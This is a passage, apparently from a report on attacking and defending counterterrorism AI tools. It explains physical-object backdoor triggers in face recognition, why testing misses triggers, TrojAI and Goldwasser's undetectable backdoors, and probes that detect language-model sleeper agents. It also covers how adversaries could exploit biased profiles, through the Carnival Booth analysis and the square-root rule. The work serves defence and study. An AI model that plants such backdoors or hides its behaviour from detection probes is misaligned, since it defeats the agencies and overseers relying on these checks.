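Most early experiments added the trigger to a digital image, which a real attacker could do only with access to the system that handles the images. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) had already tested real glasses as triggers. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven everyday objects, and put the wrong person's name on some of the photographs that included an object. They then trained three kinds of network on data in which 25% of the photographs were poisoned.

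Six of the objects worked well. In 17 of the 18 combinations of object and network, the network gave the attacker's chosen name to at least 94% of test photographs with the object, and in the other combination it did so for 81%. Earrings worked less well because the networks relied most on the middle of the face. Sunglasses and bandanas also worked less well when the researchers moved them off the face.

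In a harder version of the test, the attacker supplied pictures of only ten of the 75 people in the dataset. Wenger and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a program that searches a finished model for a small change that makes the model give every picture the same name. The table gives the results of these tests, and its attack figures come from one kind of network.

| Trigger | Attack success, ten of ten people | Attack success, ten of 75 people | Backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected |
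|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% | 85% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Tattoo outline | 99% | 97% | 0% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| White tape | 98% | 68% | 30% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Earrings | 69% | not reported | not reported |

Three other defences also did badly. Spectral signature analysis, for instance, found only about 40% of the poisoned pictures, and removing them and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Wenger and colleagues think this is because real objects look more like the normal content of photographs than digital patterns do, so they affect the network less distinctively.

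These experiments differ greatly from an agency's system. The networks chose among 10 or 75 names, while a police search compares a face with millions or billions of stored pictures. The attacker also had to poison 15% to 25% of the data in the main tests, and 15% of a billion photographs would be 150 million. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the required share may not be fixed, although they studied language models.

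*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) notes that most face recognition backdoors assume the attacker has at least some knowledge of the model and some control over it. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls attacks that require changing the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often do not know the system. Both objections are much weaker when the attacker is the supplier.

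### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A trigger might occur by chance in one ordinary input in a million. If an agency tests a tool on 10,000 ordinary inputs, the probability that at least one contains the trigger is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%

The agency would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger. Even then, the testers might not recognise the error it caused as a sign of a backdoor. A tool that is wrong in about 1% of cases makes about 100 ordinary mistakes in 10,000 tests, and one more would not stand out.

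A backdoor that hides threats is even harder to notice. Testers will see a mistake only if the trigger occurs in a real threat, because the tool is right to leave a harmless case unflagged. If one case in a million contains the trigger and one in 100,000 is a threat, the probability that 10,000 random tests include a threat with the trigger is about 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten million. Testers who look at the scores as well as the flags have a better chance of noticing the backdoor, because the trigger might give a harmless case an unusually low score.

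These calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those the tool will later receive. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that sleeper agents can react to information that appears entirely benign, such as the current year. If the trigger is next year's date, no number of tests using this year's date will activate the backdoor.

An agency can do better by choosing test inputs deliberately. It might take one case, change one irrelevant detail at a time, and check that the score stays about the same. With 50 such details and 20 possible values for each, this takes 1,000 tests per case. But Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as a type of setting and the name of an organisation. Testing every pair of values would take 490,000 tests per case.

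### What the attacker would still need

A planted backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the agency deploys the compromised model and keeps using it, and if the backdoor survives any retraining. A group that obtained a trigger from a state sponsor might not know that the agency had since replaced the model.

The trigger also has to appear in a real case and reach the model. A secret phrase in a tip could not activate a backdoor in the invented tip classifier, because that model receives only two numbers, not the tip's text. Tools that read raw text or images give an attacker many more ways to deliver a trigger.

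In passenger screening, the traveller controls only some of the data. Airlines and governments supply other data, and an official may control how the photo is taken. *FaceHack* (2020) notes that wearing accessories is not feasible at airport immigration checks, and instead uses changes to the face itself as triggers. For military targeting, Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous system with a backdoor that makes it avoid targets displaying a certain visual marker. The sensor would have to detect the marker from the right distance and angle, and soldiers on the other side might notice it too. Poor image quality may be less of an obstacle, since blurring, compression and noise did little to stop the sunglasses and bandana triggers in Wenger and colleagues' tests.

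Other checks, such as a separate program that matches names against a watchlist, may still catch a person who uses a backdoor in a risk-scoring model. Each use also leaves a record containing the trigger, which investigators could find later. Outsiders cannot rehearse on the agency's system, so their first real test of the backdoor might be during the operation. Suppliers and insiders have fewer of these problems because they may know when the model changes and how each input is processed before it reaches the model.

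### TrojAI and the search for backdoors in finished models

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the largest public effort to detect backdoors. It started the TrojAI programme in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to include removing backdoors as well as finding them. The programme concentrated on finished models because agencies often cannot inspect a supplier's training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the results.

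Weight analysis, one of the two approaches that did best, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. For a possible answer t, a program searches for the smallest change δ that satisfies:

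M(x + δ) = t for nearly every input x

Another method searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model give each possible answer. If most answers need a large change but one needs only a tiny change, that change may be the trigger. The method requires much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. Neural Cleanse belongs to the same family, and its poor results with sunglasses show a limit of searching for small changes, since a worn object can alter a large part of the picture.

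In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), Raj, Pal and Arora later looked specifically for natural triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method's five best guesses included the right trigger 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple exhaustive search.

TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are accidental weaknesses that behave like planted ones. For example, a model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. If a scanner reports such a weakness, the fault is real, but the agency could wrongly accuse its supplier of sabotage.

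Methods that worked on images often failed on text without substantial changes. Removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains unsolved, so a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, because the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

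For counterterrorism, the findings are more encouraging for small scoring models than for assistants. Weight analysis works best when there are several clean models for comparison. An agency that trains its own tip classifier can also train these, but it cannot do so for a large language model bought from a supplier.

### Undetectable backdoors

Better scanners may never catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could keep a secret key and sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

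In simplified symbols, the company delivers a model F and keeps a key k. For any input x, the key lets it calculate a slightly different input x′ such that:

F(x′) ≠ F(x)

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues give two ways to build such a backdoor, each hiding it from a different kind of inspection.

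The first works with any model and uses digital signatures, which let software check who issued a message. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The trainer adds a check that changes the model's answer when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. A tester without the key cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the change, and seeing several such inputs does not help the tester make another. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It covers only testers who query the model, so an expert who examines the model's internal structure might notice the signature check.

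The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the network's first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The trainer follows the method exactly but chooses numbers that look random and contain the key. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a lattice problem, which mathematicians believe is infeasible. This backdoor is easier to copy, because x′ is x plus the key. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

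The second result, including a similar construction for another common type of network, covers only networks with a single hidden layer and does not extend to the large networks behind modern assistants. Both results require a trainer who is malicious or has lost control of the training. The triggered input must also reach the model almost exactly as the attacker wrote it. A typed payment amount could plausibly do so, but a camera would probably spoil a change that depends on the exact value of each pixel.

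Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. One is to make the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure and used random numbers that it did not choose. This is expensive, and it works better when the trainer only rents out computing power than when it also designs the model. Another is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers, so that a tiny change has little effect. The noise must be larger than the attacker's change, so an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change. More noise also makes the tool less accurate on honest inputs.

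### Detection work in 2026

An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position than a malicious trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if an attacker can use m labelled examples to teach a model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the trigger rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

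Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof covers backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned examples, not those made by a trainer who writes a secret into the weights or, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor, manipulates the random numbers.

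The method has limited practical benefit because the defender must already have labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko expects these to come from test attacks or investigations after an incident. An agency that has never seen the trigger cannot use the method to discover a backdoor. After one confirmed incident, however, it may be able to work out the rule from collected examples and search its old cases for other uses of the trigger.

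Some newer methods need no examples of the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the sleeper agents. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing an input. The score is:

s = u · a

Here a is the list of activations and u is a direction learned from examples. A high score suggests the model is about to switch to its hidden behaviour. The probe worked even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. An agency could run such a probe on live cases, where the trigger would eventually have to appear. But researchers built these sleeper agents for study, and a trainer who knew about the probe might be able to hide the signal.

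*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, which looks for prompts related to the trigger. In one test, the backdoor responded to a marker containing the word "deployment", and the method ranked phrases about deployment highest. In another, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the backdoor, so someone checking only for bad output would have missed the clue. An investigator would still have to work out the exact trigger, but would have far fewer possibilities to test.

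These results suggest that TrojAI's conclusion about language models was somewhat too pessimistic, but they do not overturn it. They come from models with known backdoors, so researchers could check whether a method's findings were correct. An agency scanning a supplier's model would not know whether it had a backdoor.

### Checking models and suppliers

A clean scan reduces suspicion by an amount that depends on the scanner. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. The scanner detects 60% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. After a clean scan, the chance is:

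(0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

The scan reduces the estimated probability of a backdoor by a little over half. If the scanner could not detect the type of backdoor in question, the estimate would hardly change.

Smith and Ingram recommend checking a downloaded model against the supplier's digital signature or a cryptographic checksum. This detects a file replaced or altered in transit, but not a backdoor that the supplier planted before signing. An attacker who stole the signing key could also sign a compromised file. Compressing the model produces a new file, which needs its own signature.

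Smith and Ingram also advise organisations to use reputable platforms, audit outside contributions, load files in safe modes and test models in isolation before connecting them to other systems. Isolation limits what malware in the file can do during the tests, but it would not expose a backdoor the model has learned.

Supplier records should show which model a tool started from, who trained or fine-tuned it, what data they used and when they changed it. If a widely used base model turns out to have a backdoor, an agency with good records can find all its affected tools the same day. However, a dishonest supplier could leave out the step that introduced the backdoor.

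An agency can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or trusting the supplier. It runs the tool and an independently built model on the same live cases and examines those on which they disagree. If an attacker uses the trigger, the compromised model might score the case 0.02 while the other scores it 0.9. The disagreement would lead the agency to an input that testers could not have found by chance.

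Models without backdoors also disagree. If two models each wrongly flag 1% of ten million harmless travellers, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 198,000 travellers will be flagged by only one model. The agency could check only extreme differences in score. If those occurred in one harmless case in 10,000, officers would have about 1,000 extra cases to examine. Running a new version alongside the previous one is cheaper and can reveal a backdoor introduced by an update, but not one that both versions share.

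Models from two suppliers may also share a downloaded base model or scraped training data, in which case both could contain the same backdoor. The agency would need reliable supplier records to know whether its second model is independent of the first.

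## Using a bias the system already has

An adversary who cannot access a tool's data, documents or weights may still benefit from the mistakes the tool already makes. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in a model's errors or flags between groups or kinds of case. It becomes exploitable when an adversary can predict the difference and use it to get a threat past the tool or trigger a flood of false alarms.

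Critics say bias wrongs the people a tool flags, because officers stop or search harmless members of one group more often than harmless members of another. They also say it makes the tool's misses predictable. A tool can have either problem without the other. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of harmless people in group A and 0.5% in group B, but catches 80% of the threats in both. Members of A have a grievance, but an adversary gains nothing by recruiting from B. If the tool instead wrongly flags 1% of harmless people in both groups but catches 90% of the threats in A and 40% in B, it treats harmless people in both groups the same, but an adversary who knows the figures has a reason to recruit from B.

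The groups that matter for security might include customers with long account histories or tips written in a certain dialect, as well as ethnic or religious groups. An agency that tests its tool only for bias against legally protected groups could overlook the others.

*Securing AI-based Security Systems* (Scott-Hayward, 2022) lists embedded bias and adversarial attack as separate weaknesses with separate remedies. It describes more representative data and tests on particular groups as remedies for bias, and recommends training the model on examples of manipulated input to counter attacks. Both remedies can miss an exploitable bias if bias testers look only at harm to the people flagged and security testers look only for manipulation.

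### Evidence of bias in lists, profiles and classifiers

Much of the writing on bias in counterterrorism tools argues from history or from other uses of the same technology. *A Digital Extension of Historical Bias*, a legal paper on Arab Americans, says that US terrorist watchlists showed systematic bias against Muslim names, and that agencies have used the lists to train AI. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot measure the bias because the government keeps the lists secret.

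The same paper describes an older programme whose bias was explicit. From June 2002, the United States made men and teenage boys from 24 Muslim-majority countries register and give fingerprints. The government dissolved the programme in 2011. A public rule of this kind burdens everyone it covers, and everyone else can see that they are exempt.

A profile learned from past cases can fail when the next attacker is different. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, recall the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when data mining about earlier serial killers led to a widespread and false belief that the attackers were white. The pattern of terrorism also changes. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, there were just over three domestic attacks worldwide for every transnational one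 from 1970 to 2000, and more than twelve from 2005 to 2020. A profile built mainly from transnational plots would have become less useful over that time.

Removing race from the data does not necessarily remove the bias. Sharma and Nijjar (2023), in *Post-racial politics, pre-emption and in/security*, point out that neighbourhood boundaries and types of local amenities can stand in for race in crime prediction. Past policing can also distort the data. If officers search 800 people from one group and 100 from another, and 1% of each group carries something illegal, they will find eight offenders in the first group and one in the second. A model that learns from the number of offenders found will treat the first group as much more dangerous, and officers will then search that group even more. Training the model on offenders found per search would avoid this mistake.

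Sharma and Nijjar go further and call objective crime prediction impossible. Their evidence comes largely from ordinary policing, and they acknowledge that debates about predictive policing generally leave out counterterrorism. They also cite a study of more than 30,000 terrorist acts in which the chance of a new attack was essentially independent of earlier ones. This finding is a good reason to distrust forecasts of when attacks will happen, but it does not show whether a tool can rank tips or travellers.

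*A Digital Extension of Historical Bias* cites a test of face software on 1,270 faces in which error rates reached 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were as low as 0% to 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. The programs guessed whether a face was male or female, so these figures are not error rates for matching a face to a watchlist. Scott-Hayward reports that face recognition has led to false arrests, but also that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2021 that many systems worked without racial or gender bias. An agency therefore has to test whether its own product is biased.

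Text classifiers usually perform worse in languages for which their developers have few examples, and the legal paper counts language processing among the sources of bias against Arab Americans. Suppose a police force trains a classifier on 9,500 tips in English and 500 in another language, and only five of those 500 are real threats. English words for weapons appear many times in the training data, but their equivalents in the other language rarely appear and so get weights close to zero. A threat in the second language then scores little more than the starting value (0.02 in the earlier tip classifier), and the tool misses it. A tool that treats unfamiliar text as suspicious would instead flag harmless messages. Translating everything into English first may only move the problem to the translation program, which also has less training data for some languages and dialects.

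### The Carnival Booth argument

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the best-known argument that a group could exploit a profile. It examines the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US aviation regulator had deployed in 1999. CAPS compared passengers' records with a secret profile, gave each passenger a threat score, and selected those with the highest scores on each flight, plus a few passengers at random. The government did not publish the details, so Chakrabarti and Strauss pieced them together from press reports, interviews, official documents and their guesses about the technology.

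They claimed that any system of this kind is less secure than one that selects everybody at random. The argument has five premises:

1. The airport can search only a fixed share of passengers thoroughly, so every search that the profile uses is one fewer at random.
2. Passengers can tell whether the system has selected them, because officers search or question them openly.
3. A passenger's score stays about the same from one flight to the next.
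4. A member of a terrorist group who travels without a weapon does not risk arrest, so the group can find out cheaply whom the system selects.
5. The group has enough varied members that at least one gets a low score, and it has the patience to find that person.

If all five hold, the group can learn which of its members the profile overlooks and give one of them the mission. Keeping the profile secret does not prevent this, because the group can find out whom it overlooks without knowing its rules. The paper's title compares the system to a fairground stall where anyone can see whether they win.

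In an invented example, a checkpoint can thoroughly search 10 of every 100 passengers. If officers choose all ten at random, everyone has a 10% chance of being searched. If a profile picks eight and officers draw the other two at random from the remaining 92, a person known to fall outside the profile has a 2 in 92 chance, or about 2%. The checkpoint searches the same number of people in both cases, but that person's chance of being searched is nearly four fifths lower in the second.

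How much the attacker gains also depends on the basic check that every passenger goes through. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search would stop an armed attacker 75% of the time and the basic check 25% of the time. They described these values as arbitrary. In their version, CAPS searched 2% of passengers at random, and the profile selected the attacker with probability C:

P(caught) = 0.75 × (0.02 + C) + 0.25 × (0.98 − C) = 0.26 + 0.5C

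A purely random system that searched 8% of passengers would catch 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29% of attackers. CAPS therefore does better than random selection if C is above 6%, and worse if it is below. If the group knows for certain that the profile will not flag its attacker, C is 0 and the system catches 26%. The paper calls this four percentage points worse than random selection, though its own figures give a difference of three.

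No group could be completely certain, so Chakrabarti and Strauss used a computer simulation to estimate how quickly its confidence would grow. They did not know how CAPS scores were distributed, so they tried several bell-shaped curves. In one, terrorists scored 50 out of 100 on average and other passengers 30; in another, representing a highly tuned profile, the averages were 70 and 20. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and each number of trial flights. Once the simulated groups required four trips without selection before an attack, CAPS caught fewer attackers than random selection did. At six trips, the threat score no longer helped. The results changed little when they used different curves.

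The simulation's published results include how often the system caught the final attacker, but not how many members the group had to try first, which depends heavily on the quality of the profile. If terrorists average 70 and ordinary passengers 20, with the simulation's standard deviation of 20 for both groups, only about one terrorist in six would score below the cutoff for the top 6% of ordinary passengers. If the averages are 50 and 30, about seven in ten would. A better profile can therefore force a group to use more people and time, and give investigators more chances to notice it, even if the member it finally sends is just as likely to get through.

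### The reply: deterrence and weak searches

Martonosi and Barnett replied that testing a security system can also discourage an attacker. They imagined a lone terrorist who will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%. The basic check stops the attack 20% of the time and the thorough search stops it 85% of the time. The profile has a 60% chance of selecting the terrorist for the thorough search, and for simplicity there are no random searches.

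Without testing the system, the terrorist calculates the chance of success as:

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.41, or 41%

This is above 25%, so the attack goes ahead. If the terrorist tests the system first, there is a 60% chance of being selected, in which case an attack would have only a 15% chance of success and the terrorist gives up. There is a 40% chance of not being selected, and the attack that follows has an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.4 × 0.80, or 32%. Testing lowers the overall chance because a terrorist who learns of being selected gives up an attack that might have succeeded.

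They also criticised the supporters of profiling, who concentrated on finding the right passengers and said little about whether a search would find the weapon. If p₁ is the chance that the basic check stops an attacker and p₂ the chance that a thorough search does, then with few random searches:

P(caught) ≈ p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁)

If p₁ is 20% and p₂ is 25%, even a perfect profile (C = 1) raises the chance of stopping an attacker only from 20% to 25%. If p₂ is 85%, the same profile raises it to 85%.

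There was good reason to doubt the searches. In 2003, undercover testers at 15 US airports repeatedly got weapons and explosives past the screeners. On 11 September 2001, CAPS selected six of the 19 hijackers and officials selected three more because of their travel documents, but all nine boarded. Screeners were not looking for the box cutters that the hijackers carried, and the rules did not forbid them. Rarity also makes the searcher's job harder. In the identity-check experiments in *You shall not pass*, people made more mistakes on whichever kind of case was less common, even when it made up 20% of the total.

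Martonosi and Barnett therefore favoured improving the check that everyone goes through. In their rough estimate, C is 50%, p₁ is 20% and p₂ is 50%. Raising C by five percentage points would increase the chance of stopping an attacker by 1.5 points. Improving the basic check by five points would increase that chance by five points, provided the thorough search, which includes the basic check, improved equally. Chakrabarti and Strauss had reached a similar conclusion. In their model, a basic check that caught 40% of attackers instead of 25% raised the random system's success rate from 29% to 42.8%.

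Deterrence could add to this benefit. Martonosi and Barnett did not know what chance of success terrorists require before they attack, so they treated every value from 25% to 75% as equally likely. Under that assumption, when the chance of stopping an attacker rose from 35% to 40%, the overall probability of a successful attack fell from 52% to 42%, about twice the direct effect. They did not offer this as a policy recommendation because nobody knew the true values.

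### Which premises survive

The limit on searches is realistic for an airport, where passengers will not tolerate long queues. But it applies to thorough searches, and an agency can reduce the problem by improving the check that does not depend on the profile.

CAPS met the assumption that people can tell when they have been selected, at least after September 2001. Before then, according to Chakrabarti and Strauss, selection affected only the treatment of checked baggage. The assumption is much weaker for tools that work out of sight. A bank customer may never learn that software raised an alert on a payment, and someone who sends a tip does not see its score. Groups can still learn from later events, such as an arrest or a closed account, but more slowly and less reliably.

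A person's score is stable if the profile and the person's record don't change. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that officials rarely revised the CAPS profile. If an agency retrains its model often, old results become less informative, though an update could also cause the model to stop flagging someone. Travel also changes a person's record, and who ranks highest on a flight can depend on the other passengers. The simulation accounted for differences in the other passengers but did not let trial flights change a member's record.

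There is some historical evidence that groups rehearse. Chakrabarti and Strauss cited a *Newsweek* report that the September 11 hijackers had practised on the same flights they later attacked. They concluded that terrorists already knew to choose attackers by whether a profile selects them, and were doing so. Rehearsing a flight does not show this, and officials selected nearly half of the hijackers for extra screening on the day. As Martonosi and Barnett noted, the hijackers knew from their trial runs that this screening posed no threat to their plans, so they had little reason to care whether they were selected.

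The weakest premise is that a group could find a member whom the profile overlooks. Chakrabarti and Strauss supported it by pointing to the variety of people involved in terrorism, including a young white Californian who fought for the Taliban and a British citizen who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe. But these people did not all belong to one group. Martonosi and Barnett also objected that the argument treats each member's rating as independent of the others, as if intelligence services could never recognise that two dangerous people know each other.

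Group size and independence can reverse the result of their own example:

| Who plans the attack | Chance of success without testing | Chance of success after testing |
|---|---|---|
| One person who demands a 25% chance | 41% | 32% |
| Two members whose ratings are unrelated | 41% | 51% |
| Two members who always get the same rating | 41% | 32% |
| One person who would accept a 10% chance | 41% | 41% |

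Both two-member groups also require a 25% chance. When the ratings are unrelated, the chance that the profile selects both members is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the group has a 64% chance of finding a member with a low rating. Multiplying 0.64 by 0.80 gives about 51%. Carnival Booth is a serious objection to profiling against a large, patient organisation with varied members, but a weak one against a single person or a small circle that investigators already recognise as connected.

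Even where all the premises hold, the claim that every profiling system of this kind must be less secure than random selection is too strong. In the Carnival Booth model, a defeated profile catches 26% of attackers and random selection catches 29%. An undefeated profile would catch 51% if it selected half of all attackers, which is Martonosi and Barnett's guess. On these figures, profiling catches more attackers than random selection unless attackers defeat the profile about 88% of the time or more. The figures are guesses, and they count all attackers equally, although the groups that take the trouble to defeat a profile may also plan the deadliest attacks.

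### The square-root rule

William Press (2009) made a related criticism of profiling in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, without assuming that anyone tests the system. He found that even when officers know each person's risk exactly, searching people in proportion to their risk is no more efficient than choosing them at random, because officers keep searching the same harmless people.

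His model has N people, one of whom is the offender. Person i is the offender with probability pᵢ, and each search falls on person i with probability qᵢ. Officers do not remember whom they have already searched, as at a public checkpoint that the same people pass through many times. If person i is the offender, officers need 1/qᵢ searches on average to find them, so the overall average is:

average searches = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

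The problem is to make this sum as small as possible while the q values add up to 1. At the best solution, moving a little searching effort from one person to another must bring no gain, which means that pᵢ/qᵢ² has to be the same for everyone. This gives the rule:

qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ

Discover gives the example of a person from a group that is 100 times likelier to contain terrorists, whom officers should search 10 times as often. Suppose 1,000 people include ten who are each 100 times likelier than the others to be the offender. Each of the other 990 then has a probability of 1 in 1,990, and each of the ten has a probability of 100 in 1,990:

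| How officers choose | Average searches needed | Chance that a given search falls on a particular low-risk person |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 1,000 | 1 in 1,990 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 597 | 1 in 1,090 |

Searching in proportion to risk finds the offender quickly among the ten but slowly among the 990, and the two effects cancel exactly. The square-root rule still favours the ten without neglecting everyone else. In this example it also gives an adversary less to exploit, because it reduces a low-risk person's chance of a search by only 8% compared with random selection, whereas searching in proportion to risk reduces it by about half.

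The result depends heavily on the assumption that officers do not remember earlier searches. If they could line up all 1,000 people and search each one once, starting with the ten, they would need only about 254 searches on average. Press describes that procedure as one for an omnipotent authoritarian state. An agency that keeps records falls between the two cases. It could, for instance, search frequent travellers less often after several searches found nothing, but a group could then benefit from establishing a clean record.

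Press also assumed that searching the offender always identifies them, and relaxed this in an extension. If a search of person i succeeds with probability sᵢ, the best search rate is proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ). For a given pᵢ, officers should therefore search people more often when a search of them is more likely to fail, because the offender may well be somebody whom earlier searches missed.

Press's method also treats risks as fixed, which is its most important limitation against an adversary. A terrorist group that learns that officers search one kind of person more often can send another kind, which changes the risks the agency used to set its search rates. Accurate risks are hard to obtain anyway. Press himself doubted that profiling was effective, according to a University of Texas press release, *Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings*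 (2009). If officials believe that some people are 100 times as likely as others to be terrorists, under the rule they would search those people ten times as often. If the true figure is four times, they should search them only twice as often, and the higher rate would waste much of their effort. The rule is therefore more useful as a warning against concentrating searches too heavily than as a formula for setting search rates.

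### When attackers change their method

A group whose route is blocked may switch to a different kind of attack rather than a different person. Economists call this substitution. Enders and Sandler studied it in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They tracked several types of attack together and looked for changes after six government policies took effect.

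After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Making embassies harder to enter reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler add that attacks on US diplomats moved outside the protected compounds. They also say that metal detectors may have increased casualties, because in the 1970s the kidnappings that replaced hijackings hurt more people. Hijackings rose again from 1978 to 1981 as attackers found ways around the detectors.

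The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift after 1973 as one for one, meaning that the type of incident changed but the number did not. That probably overstates the case against metal detectors. Enders and Sandler found that the detectors also reduced attacks on diplomats, so some types of attack fell together. Counting incidents also gives a kidnapping the same weight as a hijacked airliner. Comparing the years before and after 1973 cannot fully separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of other changes at the time.

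Substitution also complicates Martonosi and Barnett's point about deterrence. They acknowledged that a terrorist who gives up on an aircraft may attack something else, but argued that this is true of any successful security measure. An agency should therefore judge a screening tool by its effect on all attacks, because if the agency looks only at the attacks the tool was built to prevent, it will count every displaced attack as a success.

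A group that changes methods has to learn new skills and may have to accept a less attractive target. A group that exploits a biased profile can avoid much of this, because it keeps its plan and changes only the person who carries it out.

### Random selection

Random selection gives everyone a minimum chance of being searched, and a group cannot get below it through observation. In the checkpoint example, changing from eight profile searches and two random ones to five of each raises an outsider's chance from about 2% to about 5%, but it also means three fewer searches of people whom the profile ranks highly. How much this reduces security depends on how good the profile is, which the agency may not know.

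The choice has to be properly random. Officers who pick people by eye may reproduce the profile that random selection was meant to balance, so letting a machine draw the names is safer.

Random searches can also reveal a tool's misses, as random checks on rejected tips do. Terrorists are too rare to measure this way, so an agency has to look for something more common, such as forged documents. Suppose officers check 2,000 unflagged travellers at random, 1,600 from group A and 400 from group B, and find two forged documents in A and eight in B. The rates are 0.125% and 2%, which is strong evidence that the tool overlooks document fraud in group B. This is weaker evidence that it overlooks terrorists in that group, because people with forged documents may differ from terrorists in many ways.

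### Measuring errors by group

Comparing error rates between groups can reveal a bias before an adversary uses it, but false positive rates are easier to measure than false negative rates. False positive rates are usually easy to estimate because nearly everyone is harmless. If a tool flags 1,500 of 50,000 harmless people in a group, its false positive rate is 3%, give or take about 0.15 percentage points.

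An agency can measure a tool's miss rate only against confirmed threats, and any one group may account for too few of them to prove much, as with Skynet's seven couriers. The agency can therefore have good evidence on whether the tool burdens a group unfairly but almost none on whether it misses threats from that group.

Some tools allow better tests. For face recognition, the agency can photograph thousands of volunteers from every group twice and count how often the software fails to match the two pictures. For a text classifier, fluent speakers can write the same threat in several languages, and the agency can compare the scores. If the English version scores 0.8 and another scores 0.1, the tool has a weakness that needs attention, even if the agency has few examples of real threats in that language. The speakers should write the messages themselves, because a literal translation may contain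 none of the slang or dialect that causes the problem.

Deciding which groups to compare is harder. A list of legally protected groups is a starting point, but dividing cases by age, language, route, type of payment and length of record produces thousands of combinations. If each of 1,000 combinations had a 5% chance of a misleading result, about 50 would look biased by accident. The agency can use one set of cases to find suspicious combinations and a fresh set to check them.

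A bias that an audit finds may have entered the data by accident or through deliberate poisoning. Its effect on missed threats is the same either way, so the agency can begin to correct it before it knows the cause.

### Where fairness and security agree or conflict

Some measures improve both fairness and security. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* examined police decisions about whom to frisk for weapons and found that officers responded only slightly to risk, frisking even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. By frisking only the people most likely to carry a weapon, they could have found almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, particularly from minorities. Risk is harder to estimate in counterterrorism because terrorist plots are much rarer than illegal weapons, but the result shows that a biased practice can burden a group without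 making anyone safer.

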